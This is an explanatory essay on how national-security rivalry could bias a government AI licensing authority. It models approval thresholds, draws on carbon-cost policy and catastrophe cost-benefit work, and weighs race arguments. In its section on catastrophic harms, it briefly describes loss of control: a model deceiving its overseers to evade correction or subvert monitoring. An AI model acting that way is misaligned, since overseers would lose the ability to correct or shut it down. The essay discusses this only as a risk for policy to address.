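# National-security pressure on a government AI licensing authority during an international race

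## What is an AI licensing authority, and why might it fail to be neutral?

An AI licensing authority is a public body whose approval a developer needs, in law or in practice, before releasing a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it, either to the public or only to selected users. To get a licence, a developer would normally have to show that the model meets a set of safety standards. The authority could then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions.

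Governments already license some other hazardous products. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as examples for AI regulation to follow. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The drug regulator follows a product from early research to monitoring after sale, and the nuclear regulator requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Governments have mostly regulated after a disaster. The United States, for example, created its aviation authority in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue for deciding on AI rules in advance because, if an AI system surpasses human intelligence and works against human interests, people may not recover and be able to write the rules afterward.

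### What a licence would cover

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early, detailed case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, so the idea did not come only from the industry's critics. They saw three problems with letting developers decide when to release a model. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread through theft, leaks and open publication, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. Licensing lets a regulator make a decision before harm occurs instead of only imposing fines afterwards. But they thought it was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder tools looked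 inadequate, and they feared that it would overburden the developers of 2023's models.

OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the US government turned against regulation that might slow the industry. The idea came back in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments should ultimately be able to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argued for mandatory vetting, with no public release for a model that fails. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, US Senate negotiators wanted to write such a power into law.

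American agencies already review frontier models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up the framework for these reviews as voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people.

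A licence can limit how a model is released. Under the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a plan addressed to the US Congress, an oversight body would decide how widely each model could be released based on its risk. A low-risk model could be released as open source for anyone to download, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

A licence for release does not cover internal use, in which a model's developer or government agencies use it without releasing it to the public. Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers run models internally and try them out on paid testers well before launch, and that some models may never go on sale because the developer profits from what the model invents. They therefore suggested that a licence for development might also be needed, much as experimental aircraft in the United States need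 a special certificate before anyone may test them. A government can also refuse a public release and still let its own agencies run the model, so a refusal need not deprive the armed forces of it.

### Catastrophe and the neutral decider

Only extreme harms would justify such a strong power. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind serious physical harm, or the breakdown of important social functions, on a global scale, caused by deliberate misuse or accident. They listed capabilities that could lead to such harm, including helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons and mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

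Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. This can happen without a malicious user. Anderljung and colleagues described a model that evades human control by deceiving its overseers. They did not know whether models would develop that way, but thought it rash to dismiss the possibility. By 2026 Anthropic was proposing that developers report to the government within 15 days if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring and thereby materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The proposal excluded deception during tests designed to provoke it.

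An engineered disease or an AI system beyond anyone's control would spread past the borders of the country that approved the release. Much of the harm would fall on people who had no vote there and no say in the regulator's decision. We can measure how far a national decision departs from one that takes them into account by comparing it with the choice of a neutral decider, an authority that counts benefits and harms to everyone equally, whatever their country. If a release cures a disease, this authority counts the benefit to every patient. A military or commercial lead for one state adds nothing to its total, because the winner's gain and the loser's loss cancel.

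A neutral decision-maker does not favor any side. It would still accept some risk of catastrophe for large enough benefits, and it can misread the evidence like anyone else.

### The unilateralist's curse

There is a case for giving the decision to one authority even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harm can follow even when everyone involved wants only the common good. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, judged that a few could do little harm and had a dozen or two shipped from England. His decision was enough to introduce them, however many others would have judged differently.

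That is the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide, and harmful steps happen too often. The model behind it is short. Let the true value of the step be V\*, counting everyone's gains and losses. None of the N actors knows V\*. Each sees an estimate, V\* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and average out to nothing. If V\* is negative, each actor has some chance p of an error large enough to make the step look worthwhile. The chance that all N of them correctly hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is

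P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a harmful release has a true value of −1, and an authority estimates that value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The authority approves the release only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If two countries each have such an authority, their errors are independent, and either can approve the release, then both must reject it to block it. The chance of that is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, so at least one approves the release about 29% of the time.

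Bias raises the chance of a wrongful approval faster than adding authorities does. If an authority overestimates the value of releases by one standard deviation, its estimates for a release with a true value of −1 centre on zero, so it wrongly approves that release 50% of the time. With two such authorities judging independently, at least one approves it 75% of the time. The same formula gives the rest of this table, which shows the chance that at least one authority approves the release.

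| Actors able to release | No bias | Each overestimates by half a standard deviation | Each overestimates by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% | 97% |

The overestimate can come from what the government values rather than from an error of fact. A government might judge the danger correctly and then add +1 for the lead it would gain over its rivals. It would approve exactly as often as a government that had misread the tests by the same amount.

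A badly biased licensing authority can still be better than letting each company decide for itself. In the table, a single authority with a bias of one standard deviation approves the harmful release 50% of the time. If five unbiased developers were each free to release, at least one would do so 58% of the time. Developers also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and if they shared the authority's bias, the figure would be 97%. The biased authority is still much worse than a neutral one, which would approve the harmful release 16% of the time. If the alternative is only two unbiased actors, a bias of slightly less than half a standard deviation is enough to cancel the benefit of having a single decider.

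These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real regulators. They rest on the strong assumption that regulators make mistakes independently. Two regulators who read the same test results will often make the same mistake, and the 29% then falls back towards 16%. But two regulators who both overestimate by one standard deviation still approve the harmful release half the time, even if they always agree with each other.

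Caution also blocks some good releases. If a release has a true value of +1, a single unbiased authority wrongly refuses it 16% of the time, while two authorities, either of which can approve it, both refuse it less than 3% of the time. A single authority with the upward bias would also block few good releases. Its errors are worse only to the extent that a harmful release does more damage, or is harder to undo, than a delay to a good one. That difference is debatable for ordinary software but clear for the catastrophes that licensing is supposed to prevent.

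### One decider, and two warnings

Bostrom and colleagues considered several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The actors could pool their information, though people often still disagree afterward. Each actor could also require a margin of safety before acting, because a lone optimist is probably mistaken. In one version of the model, the best margin is about half a standard deviation for two actors and one standard deviation for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people would reliably reason this way.

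The simplest remedy is to let one actor decide for everyone. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of a rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may take it. Although height has nothing to do with judgment, the rule works because the group no longer follows its most optimistic member. If the decider is unbiased, the group's decision will be too. A licensing authority plays the same role among the developers of one country, and is better qualified to decide than someone chosen by height.

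They warned that the tallest-decides rule does not protect against bias or error in the tallest person. The same limit applies to a national authority. Giving it sole control of the decision removes the effect of having many deciders, as shown by moving from the lower rows of the table to the top one, but does not remove the authority's own bias.

The other warning is that relying on national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries. Actors can escape the curse by deferring to the law, but where no international law applies, the country that rates a step most highly is the one most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues imagined twenty countries able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them. Twenty national licensing authorities would be in the same position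 with a dangerous AI model. In the paper's mathematical model, a majority vote among the countries would do far better because the middle estimate would decide instead of the highest, but states would have to agree to be outvoted.

### The question for a state in a race

Most published concerns about a licensing authority's neutrality are about other kinds of bias. Anderljung and colleagues feared capture, in which a regulator that understands less than the companies it oversees ends up serving them. Sexton warned that an authority inside the executive branch would invite interference from the White House, and the Cato Institute (2026) expected such an agency to punish companies that were out of political favour. Anthropic's framework offers safeguards against overreach, such as requiring the agency to go to court or limiting it to a fixed list of violations instead of its own assessment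 of the risk. These safeguards mostly restrain an agency that blocks too much, and none of them provides a way to appeal if someone thinks the agency has let a dangerous model through.

An authority that belongs to a state racing its rivals might approve releases that a neutral decider would refuse. Rivalry could also give it a reason to refuse some releases that a neutral decider would allow. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, argued for licensing in 2023 partly because it would keep the most capable models from America's competitors, and Mark and Scher count national competitiveness among the benefits of licensing.

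Bostrom and colleagues assumed that a step has the same value whoever takes it, so the unilateralist's curse cannot settle the matter by itself. Governments in a race believe that the value depends on who takes the step. Each would rather reach a capability first than see a rival do so, and each can argue that its own release is the safer one. A neutral decider would give no weight to the preference for being first, which is a matter of national advantage, but would have to count the safety claim as a reason if it is true.

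## How much more risk would a national regulator accept than a neutral one?

No test can prove that a frontier model is perfectly safe, so a licensing authority must decide how much risk to accept. Its approval threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still approve a release. A neutral regulator would set this threshold by comparing the benefits of a release with its possible losses. A national regulator would make the same comparison but count only the benefits and losses to its own country.

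### The two thresholds

Suppose a release would bring the world a benefit B. Let p now stand for the probability that the release causes a catastrophe, and L for what that catastrophe would cost the world. B and L can be in lives, dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both. The neutral decider expects to gain B and to lose pL, so it approves when B is larger than pL, or

p < B/L

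If B = 10 and L = 10,000, the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the release is good, and the threshold is 0.1%. This assumes people keep the benefit even if the catastrophe happens. If they would lose it, the threshold is B/(B + L), or 0.0999%, so the assumption hardly matters.

A national decider counts only the share b of the benefit that its own country receives and the share s of the loss that its own country bears. It also adds its national advantage A, the power or wealth it gains relative to rival states, which the neutral decider leaves out. The national decider approves when bB + A is larger than psL, or

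p < (bB + A)/(sL)

Suppose the developer's home country receives half of the benefit but has 5% of the world's people and would suffer 5% of the loss. Its regulator would weigh a benefit of 5 against a loss of 500 and accept a risk of up to 1%, ten times the neutral threshold. If the release also gave the country an advantage worth 5, its threshold would rise to 2%.

| Decider | Gain counted | Loss counted | Approval threshold |
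|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| National, b = 0.05, s = 0.05, A = 0 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1% |
| National, b = 0.02, s = 0.05, A = 0 | 0.2 | 500 | 0.04% |
| National, b = 0.5, s = 0.05, A = 0 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| National, b = 0.05, s = 0.05, A = 5 | 5.5 | 500 | 1.1% |
| National, b = 0.5, s = 0.05, A = 5 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

A regulator that ignores foreigners can still be as strict as a neutral one, or stricter. When b = s and A = 0, the authority leaves out 95% of the loss and 95% of the benefit, so its threshold is the same as the neutral one. A country that would get only 2% of the benefit and 5% of the loss is stricter than a neutral decider. The standard loosens when the country's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm, or when the government gives weight to getting ahead.

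Both conditions plausibly hold for a state with leading AI developers. Profits, tax revenue and early use of a model go disproportionately to the developer's home country, while an engineered disease would spread everywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described the dangers of advanced AI as global externalities, meaning harms that one party imposes on others without compensating them. Ho and colleagues expected the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states less willing to regulate it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

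Dividing the national threshold by the neutral one gives (b + A/B)/s, which is 20 in the last row of the table. This ratio does not depend on L, so people who disagree about how terrible a catastrophe would be will disagree about both thresholds but not about the ratio between them. If L were 100,000 instead of 10,000, the neutral threshold would fall to 0.01% and the national one to 0.2%.

The gap matters for releases whose risk lies between the two thresholds. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of catastrophe and the numbers in the last row apply. The home country expects to gain 5 from using the model and 5 from its lead, and to lose 5 from the risk, for a net gain of 5. Other countries also gain 5 from using the model, but they lose 5 in relative power and an expected 95 from the risk. Approving the release is therefore the right decision for the authority's own country, even though it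 leaves the world as a whole 90 worse off.

Risk accumulates over repeated approvals. If an authority approves 35 releases that each carry an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is slightly over 50%. If each release carries a 0.1% risk, the chance is about 3.4%.

These formulas assume that a refusal leaves the world unchanged, though a rival might release a similar model anyway. They also assume that the authority estimates p correctly.

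### Do regulators count harm abroad?

Carbon dioxide regulation offers a way to check how governments set s in practice. The gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Texas does the same damage around the world as a ton emitted in India. To decide whether a regulation is worth its cost, American agencies have used the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from one more metric ton of emissions. They have to choose whether to include damage outside the United States in that estimate.

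Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and to report any foreign effects separately. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had acted arbitrarily by putting no dollar value on carbon emissions in a fuel economy rule. Agencies then produced their own estimates, from $0 to $159 a ton, some covering damage worldwide and others only damage in the US.

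The Obama administration set up a working group to agree on one set of figures, and the group chose to count global damage. It reasoned that American emissions harm people everywhere and that the United States could not solve the problem alone. The first Trump administration disbanded the group in 2017 and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recalculated the figures to count only domestic damage.

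The EPA used the same economic models before and after the change, which makes its estimates unusually easy to compare. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, lists both sets of estimates at the same discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future damage. At 3%, the estimated damage from a ton emitted in 2020 was $50 worldwide and $7 in the United States. The costs of cutting emissions fall mostly on American companies and consumers, so b is close to 1 here. Since s is 7/50, or 14%, a regulator that counts only effects on Americans tolerates about seven times as much damage for the same saving.

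The next two administrations changed the policy again.

| Administration | Whose damage counts | Value per metric ton of CO2 | Emissions year and discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | The world's | $50 | 2020, 3% |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | $7 | 2020, 3% |
| Biden, from 2021 | The world's | $51 | 2020, 3% |
| Biden, from 2023 | The world's | $190 | 2020, 2% |
| Trump, from May 2025 | Americans', if anyone's | None | None |

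The Biden administration restored the global estimates and adjusted them for inflation, which produced the interim value of $51 a ton reported in E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*. In 2023 the budget office rewrote Circular A-4 to recommend global figures for greenhouse gases, and EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* replaced the old estimates. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the new ones, including $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030. Both the $51 and $190 figures are global, so the increase came from newer models and a lower discount rate.

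In its 2019 rule on power plants, the first Trump administration's EPA used low values, between $1 and $8 a ton, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Similar figures helped justify the repeal or weakening of several earlier rules. The EPA also published results that included global damage, so officials knew roughly how much foreign harm they were leaving out, but it did not base the rule on those results.

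In 2025 the second Trump administration went further. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then the White House's acting head of regulation, told agencies that they would have to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law required them to consider emissions, they should do the minimum and look only at domestic effects, unless the law also required them to look abroad. Even when they measured the quantity of emissions, they should not convert it into money, because Clark considered the uncertainties too great.

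That is still the approach in 2026. In February the EPA repealed its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its analysis of the repeal included no climate costs, for Americans or anyone else. The EPA argued that the repeal would change temperatures only slightly, by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August by the environmental economics think tank Resources for the Future, responds that small changes from many policies add up, and that analysts should include the uncertainty in their calculations instead of setting climate costs to zero. In October the administration also announced the end of the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*).

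A regulator that leaves out the damage entirely sets s to zero in the formula for a national decider, so it will approve anything with a positive benefit, whatever the risk.

Economists have tried to measure the American share of climate damage, but it remains uncertain. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025, revised October 2026), by Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, most of them EPA economists writing in a personal capacity, compares several methods. Three models that add up separate kinds of damage put the cost to Americans of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 at $21, $24 and $36. That is 9% to 16% of the EPA's global figure of $230, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Another method, which combines the effect on economic output with deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke, gives $46 to $99. None of these estimates fully covers harm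 that reaches Americans through other countries, such as broken supply chains, wars and migration.

Supporters of global figures use this last point to argue that a purely domestic figure understates even the harm to Americans. They also hope that other countries will respond to American emissions cuts with their own. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and think an American agency should answer for effects on Americans. An AI licensing authority would face the same disagreement. A pandemic that started abroad would soon reach the authority's own citizens, and its willingness to count foreign deaths might encourage a rival's regulator to do the same.

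Climate policy is an imperfect guide to AI licensing. It divides American parties sharply, and climate damage builds up over decades, while an AI catastrophe could kill a regulator's own citizens within weeks. Circular A-4 also covers regulations, not individual licences, so a licensing authority might never have to publish a cost-benefit analysis. But the record shows that a national regulator does not consistently count foreign harm. Over sixteen years, the American government switched between counting it and excluding it each time the party in power changed, without any matching change in the science.

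### The case from a country's own citizens

A government that cares only about its own citizens might still be careful. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the deaths of a country's own citizens justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They used the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and did not rely on any duty to foreigners or future generations.

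"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and considers AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treated as independent, these give a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident in that time.

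Shulman and Thornley then listed measures the US government could take, including better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expected these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Reducing the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore reduces each American's risk of dying in it by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.

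Shulman and Thornley converted the 181,500 lives into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to reduce small risks. If people will pay $700 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. That is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and it makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion. Their calculation assumes that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

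These assumptions were deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley thought a reduction of 0.5 percentage points was more realistic, which makes the benefits over 5 times the costs. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

If a 0.1% chance of catastrophe costs Americans $1.27 trillion, a release worth $100 billion to them is justified only if its risk of catastrophe is below about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,700. A government that approved a 2% risk would have to believe the release was worth about $25 trillion to the country, most of a year's American economic output. The 2% in the worked example came from assuming that the benefit to the world was a thousandth of the loss. If every life counts at $7 million, the deaths of 5 billion people are a loss of $35,000 trillion, so that release would have to be worth $35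 trillion to the world, and few releases could come close to that.

Suppose instead that the release is worth $200 billion to the world, with half going to Americans. The neutral threshold is then about 1 in 175,000. The national threshold of 1 in 12,700 is still about fourteen times looser, but both are so strict that the difference may not matter in practice. No safety test available to a regulator can tell the two risks apart, and a regulator applying either threshold would refuse any model with a realistic chance of causing a catastrophe.

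A large country has so many lives at stake that its own share of the loss would be enormous. This is a strong argument against the idea that a national regulator must be careless because most of the victims would be foreign. The argument is weaker for a small country. A country of 5 million people would lose only about $19 trillion at the same value per life, so it could rationally accept a risk of about 1 in 190 for a benefit of $100 billion.

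Self-interest also doesn't justify enough safety when one country bears the whole cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans would be $646 billion, less than the cost, but the measure would be worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. If every life were valued at $7 million, the discounted benefit to the world would be about $18 trillion. Refusing a release can be a measure of this kind if the home country gives up most of the release's benefits while everyone shares the added safety.

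### National advantage and mistaken probabilities

Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not include A, the value a government places on its lead over rivals. A government can accept every figure in the calculation and still approve a dangerous release if it values that lead highly enough. For the release worth $100 billion to Americans, the threshold rises from 1 in 12,700 to about 1 in 1,150 if officials think the release also brings an advantage worth $1 trillion, and to about 1 in 126 if they value the advantage at $10 trillion.

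There is no accepted way to check such a number. Economists can estimate the value of a life from wages in dangerous jobs and sales of smoke alarms, but there is no market for small amounts of military superiority. Officials who believe losing the race would mean losing a war could value the lead at almost anything. The high value agencies put on citizens' lives limits the risk they accept only if they also have to state and defend a figure for A. Shulman and Thornley themselves warned that competing nations may cut corners in a race to build AI.

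The calculation also depends on p, the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose officials believe that a release worth $100 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. They would approve it in good faith, even though it would cause an expected 181,500 American deaths. An agency can correct its estimate of the risk from car accidents using last year's deaths, but there has never been a catastrophe of this size to check an AI estimate against. Shulman and Thornley called their estimates for AI the most speculative of the three risks they considered. Rivalry may also push officials towards the lower estimates.

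Governments have not behaved as the calculation recommends. Shulman and Thornley reported that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They argued that such disasters are hard to imagine and that politicians are not rewarded for preventing them. When the EPA repealed its vehicle standards, it counted neither climate damage nor the effects of local air pollution on Americans. In November 2026, Resources for the Future estimated that the extra pollution would add about $780 billion to the cost of repealing the vehicle and power plant standards. A regulator can neglect its own citizens when the harm is uncertain or politically inconvenient.

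How an authority treats uncertainty may matter as much as whose lives it counts. Clark's guidance makes uncertainty a reason to leave harm out of the calculation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argued for the opposite rule, based on the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. In their view, this principle and the right to life already oblige states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and no court has to accept their extension of it to AI. An authority that followed it would treat a p it could not estimate as a reason to refuse, while one that followed Clark's approach would count p as zero and approve.

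## Does the danger of a rival going first justify approval?

The approval thresholds so far assume that a refusal leaves the world unchanged, which may be wrong in a race. If an American authority refuses a model, a Chinese developer might release a similar one a few months later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A neutral authority gives harm from that release the same weight as harm from the model it refused, so if it has power over only one country, it has to consider what happens after a refusal.

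### When approval prevents a riskier release

After a refusal, the rival releases a comparable model with probability q, and that release causes a catastrophe with probability r. B and L are still the world's benefit and loss, and p is the risk of the home release. If the rival's model would bring the world the same benefit, the world expects to gain qB and lose qrL after a refusal.

Displacement is the case in which approving a release at home prevents a rival's riskier release. If approval is certain to do that, the world expects to gain B and lose pL. A neutral decider approves when B − pL is larger than qB − qrL, or

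p < (1 − q)B/L + qr

If approval does not stop the rival, the world faces the rival's risk either way, and the home release adds its own. Approval then gains the world only (1 − q)B, the benefit it would have missed if the rival had held back. The threshold is about

p < (1 − q)B/L

Suppose that B/L is 0.1%, the neutral threshold from the earlier example, q is 0.5, and r is 4%. The neutral decider then accepts a risk of up to 2.05% with displacement, but only about 0.05% without it. The lower limit is half what it would be in a world with no rival, because there is an even chance that people will get the benefit anyway. A model with a 1% risk is therefore within the limit if there is displacement, but its risk is twenty times the limit if there isn't.

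Approval may not always stop a rival who would otherwise have released. If d is the probability that it does, the threshold is about (1 − q)B/L + dqr.

| q | r | Approval certainly stops the rival | 1 in 10 chance that it does | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.05% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.49% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 3.61% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
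| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.055% | 0.05% |

Two people who agree about the home model can still disagree about approving it if they disagree about displacement, q or r. When r is 4%, a 1 in 40 chance of displacement is enough to bring the threshold back up to 0.1%, and a higher chance makes the neutral decider laxer than it would be without a rival. A developer who wants a licence has a reason to argue that the chance is higher, and a regulator has little evidence to check that claim.

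Approval could also make a rival's release more likely, because the rival might steal the model, copy its methods or hurry to catch up. If approval raises that probability, q, from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.4 percentage points of risk from the rival. The extra benefit of approval justifies only 0.05 points of added risk, so a neutral decider would refuse even a perfectly safe model.

The misuse dangers of the two releases partly overlap, though the formulas treat them as separate. If a terrorist could use either model to make the same weapon, and the rival's model will appear in three months regardless, the home release mainly brings the danger forward by three months. p should then include only the risk that the home release adds.

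Like the neutral decider, a national regulator weighs the rival's release, but it also counts the loss of its country's lead. The country in the earlier example receives half the benefit of its own release, would bear 5% of a catastrophe and values its lead at 5. If a rival's release would give it 5% of the benefit and reduce its relative power by 5, and displacement is certain, its threshold is 4.45%, compared with 2.05% for the neutral decider. Its threshold was twenty times the neutral one without a rival but is only about twice as high with one, because both deciders are mostly reacting to the same foreign danger. If displacement is real, a neutral decider would accept much of the reasoning that looks like national bias.

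### The case for speed

The best-known advocate of speed in 2026 was David Sacks, a former White House AI and crypto czar. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that on June 8 Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. Later that month, the White House restricted access to several new American models. Sacks responded that Trump had been right to treat AI as a global race won by innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, which reported the remark, noted that the government could limit how fast American developers moved while their Chinese rivals faced no such limit.

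The argument against requiring approval is that the American lead is short, approval takes time, and Chinese developers will use that time to pass the Americans. On this view, a government should let developers release their models and hold them responsible if something goes wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks favoured product liability over an approval regime. Liability works poorly for the harms that licensing is meant to prevent, because no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

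Sacks also thought the danger was small. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fear that AI could harm people as "becoming a panic". That belief supports approval because it implies a low p, but it also weakens the claim that an American release protects the world from a Chinese one. If frontier models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, r is low too, and displacing a Chinese release prevents little harm, which leaves national advantage as the remaining argument for going first. If r is 0.1%, the neutral threshold is 0.1% even when displacement is certain.

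The claim that regulation doesn't slow Chinese developers is also doubtful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that China's 2023 rules delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months while regulators completed the required security assessment. These rules do more to control political content than to prevent catastrophes, so they may slow a Chinese release without making it much safer.

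An older version of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected it to give its owner "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the reasoning that the United States would be at an adversary's mercy if the adversary got superintelligence first. On this view, a race is therefore inevitable, attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive, and a coalition of democracies should win. Advocates often add that a comfortable lead would leave extra time for safety work. In November 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first.

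In this version, displacement could work because a country with overwhelming military power could stop its rivals from finishing their own systems. But the country would have to turn a temporary lead into dominance before anyone else caught up. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this is possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite his argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, as well as analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

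Military advantage is a poor reason to approve a release, because the government can use the model even if the authority refuses to license its release. Refusal may also protect the country's lead, since a rival cannot study or copy the outputs of a model it cannot access. Aschenbrenner's reasoning applies much more to a licence for development than to one for release.

The race could also affect whose values shape the world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that AI should develop with democratic values in mind. A neutral decider would have reason to take this argument seriously, because preventing permanent repression would protect the people who would otherwise live under it, as well as shift power from one state to another. But the decider would also have to consider that the winning democracy might abuse its new power, at home or abroad.

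### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepted national security as the goal and asked whether deregulation achieves it. Abiri disputed the three assumptions this strategy depends on: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and that arriving first adds more to security than it takes away.

A lead in AI can shrink quickly. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking by users fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Methods spread through published research, freely downloadable models, theft and staff who change jobs. Abiri argued that good rules can speed companies up. For example, the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months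 to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines. A race without safeguards would also spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to a country's enemies, and later lead to systems that nobody could control.

The evidence on delay is the least convincing part. A drug review of 9.9 months is fast for medicine but longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI. ERNIE Bot's six-month wait would also use up most of that lead. Abiri found, however, that Chinese regulators later cleared most leading models within weeks, once developers had standard paperwork, so long delays are avoidable. But a country with a badly run licensing authority could still lose its lead.

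The rapid spread of AI also has consequences that Abiri did not pursue. If rivals can match any model within months, q is high and approval at home is unlikely to stop them. That points to the very low threshold of (1 − q)B/L, which supports strict licensing. But refusal also achieves less, particularly against misuse, because a dangerous capability will soon be available elsewhere.

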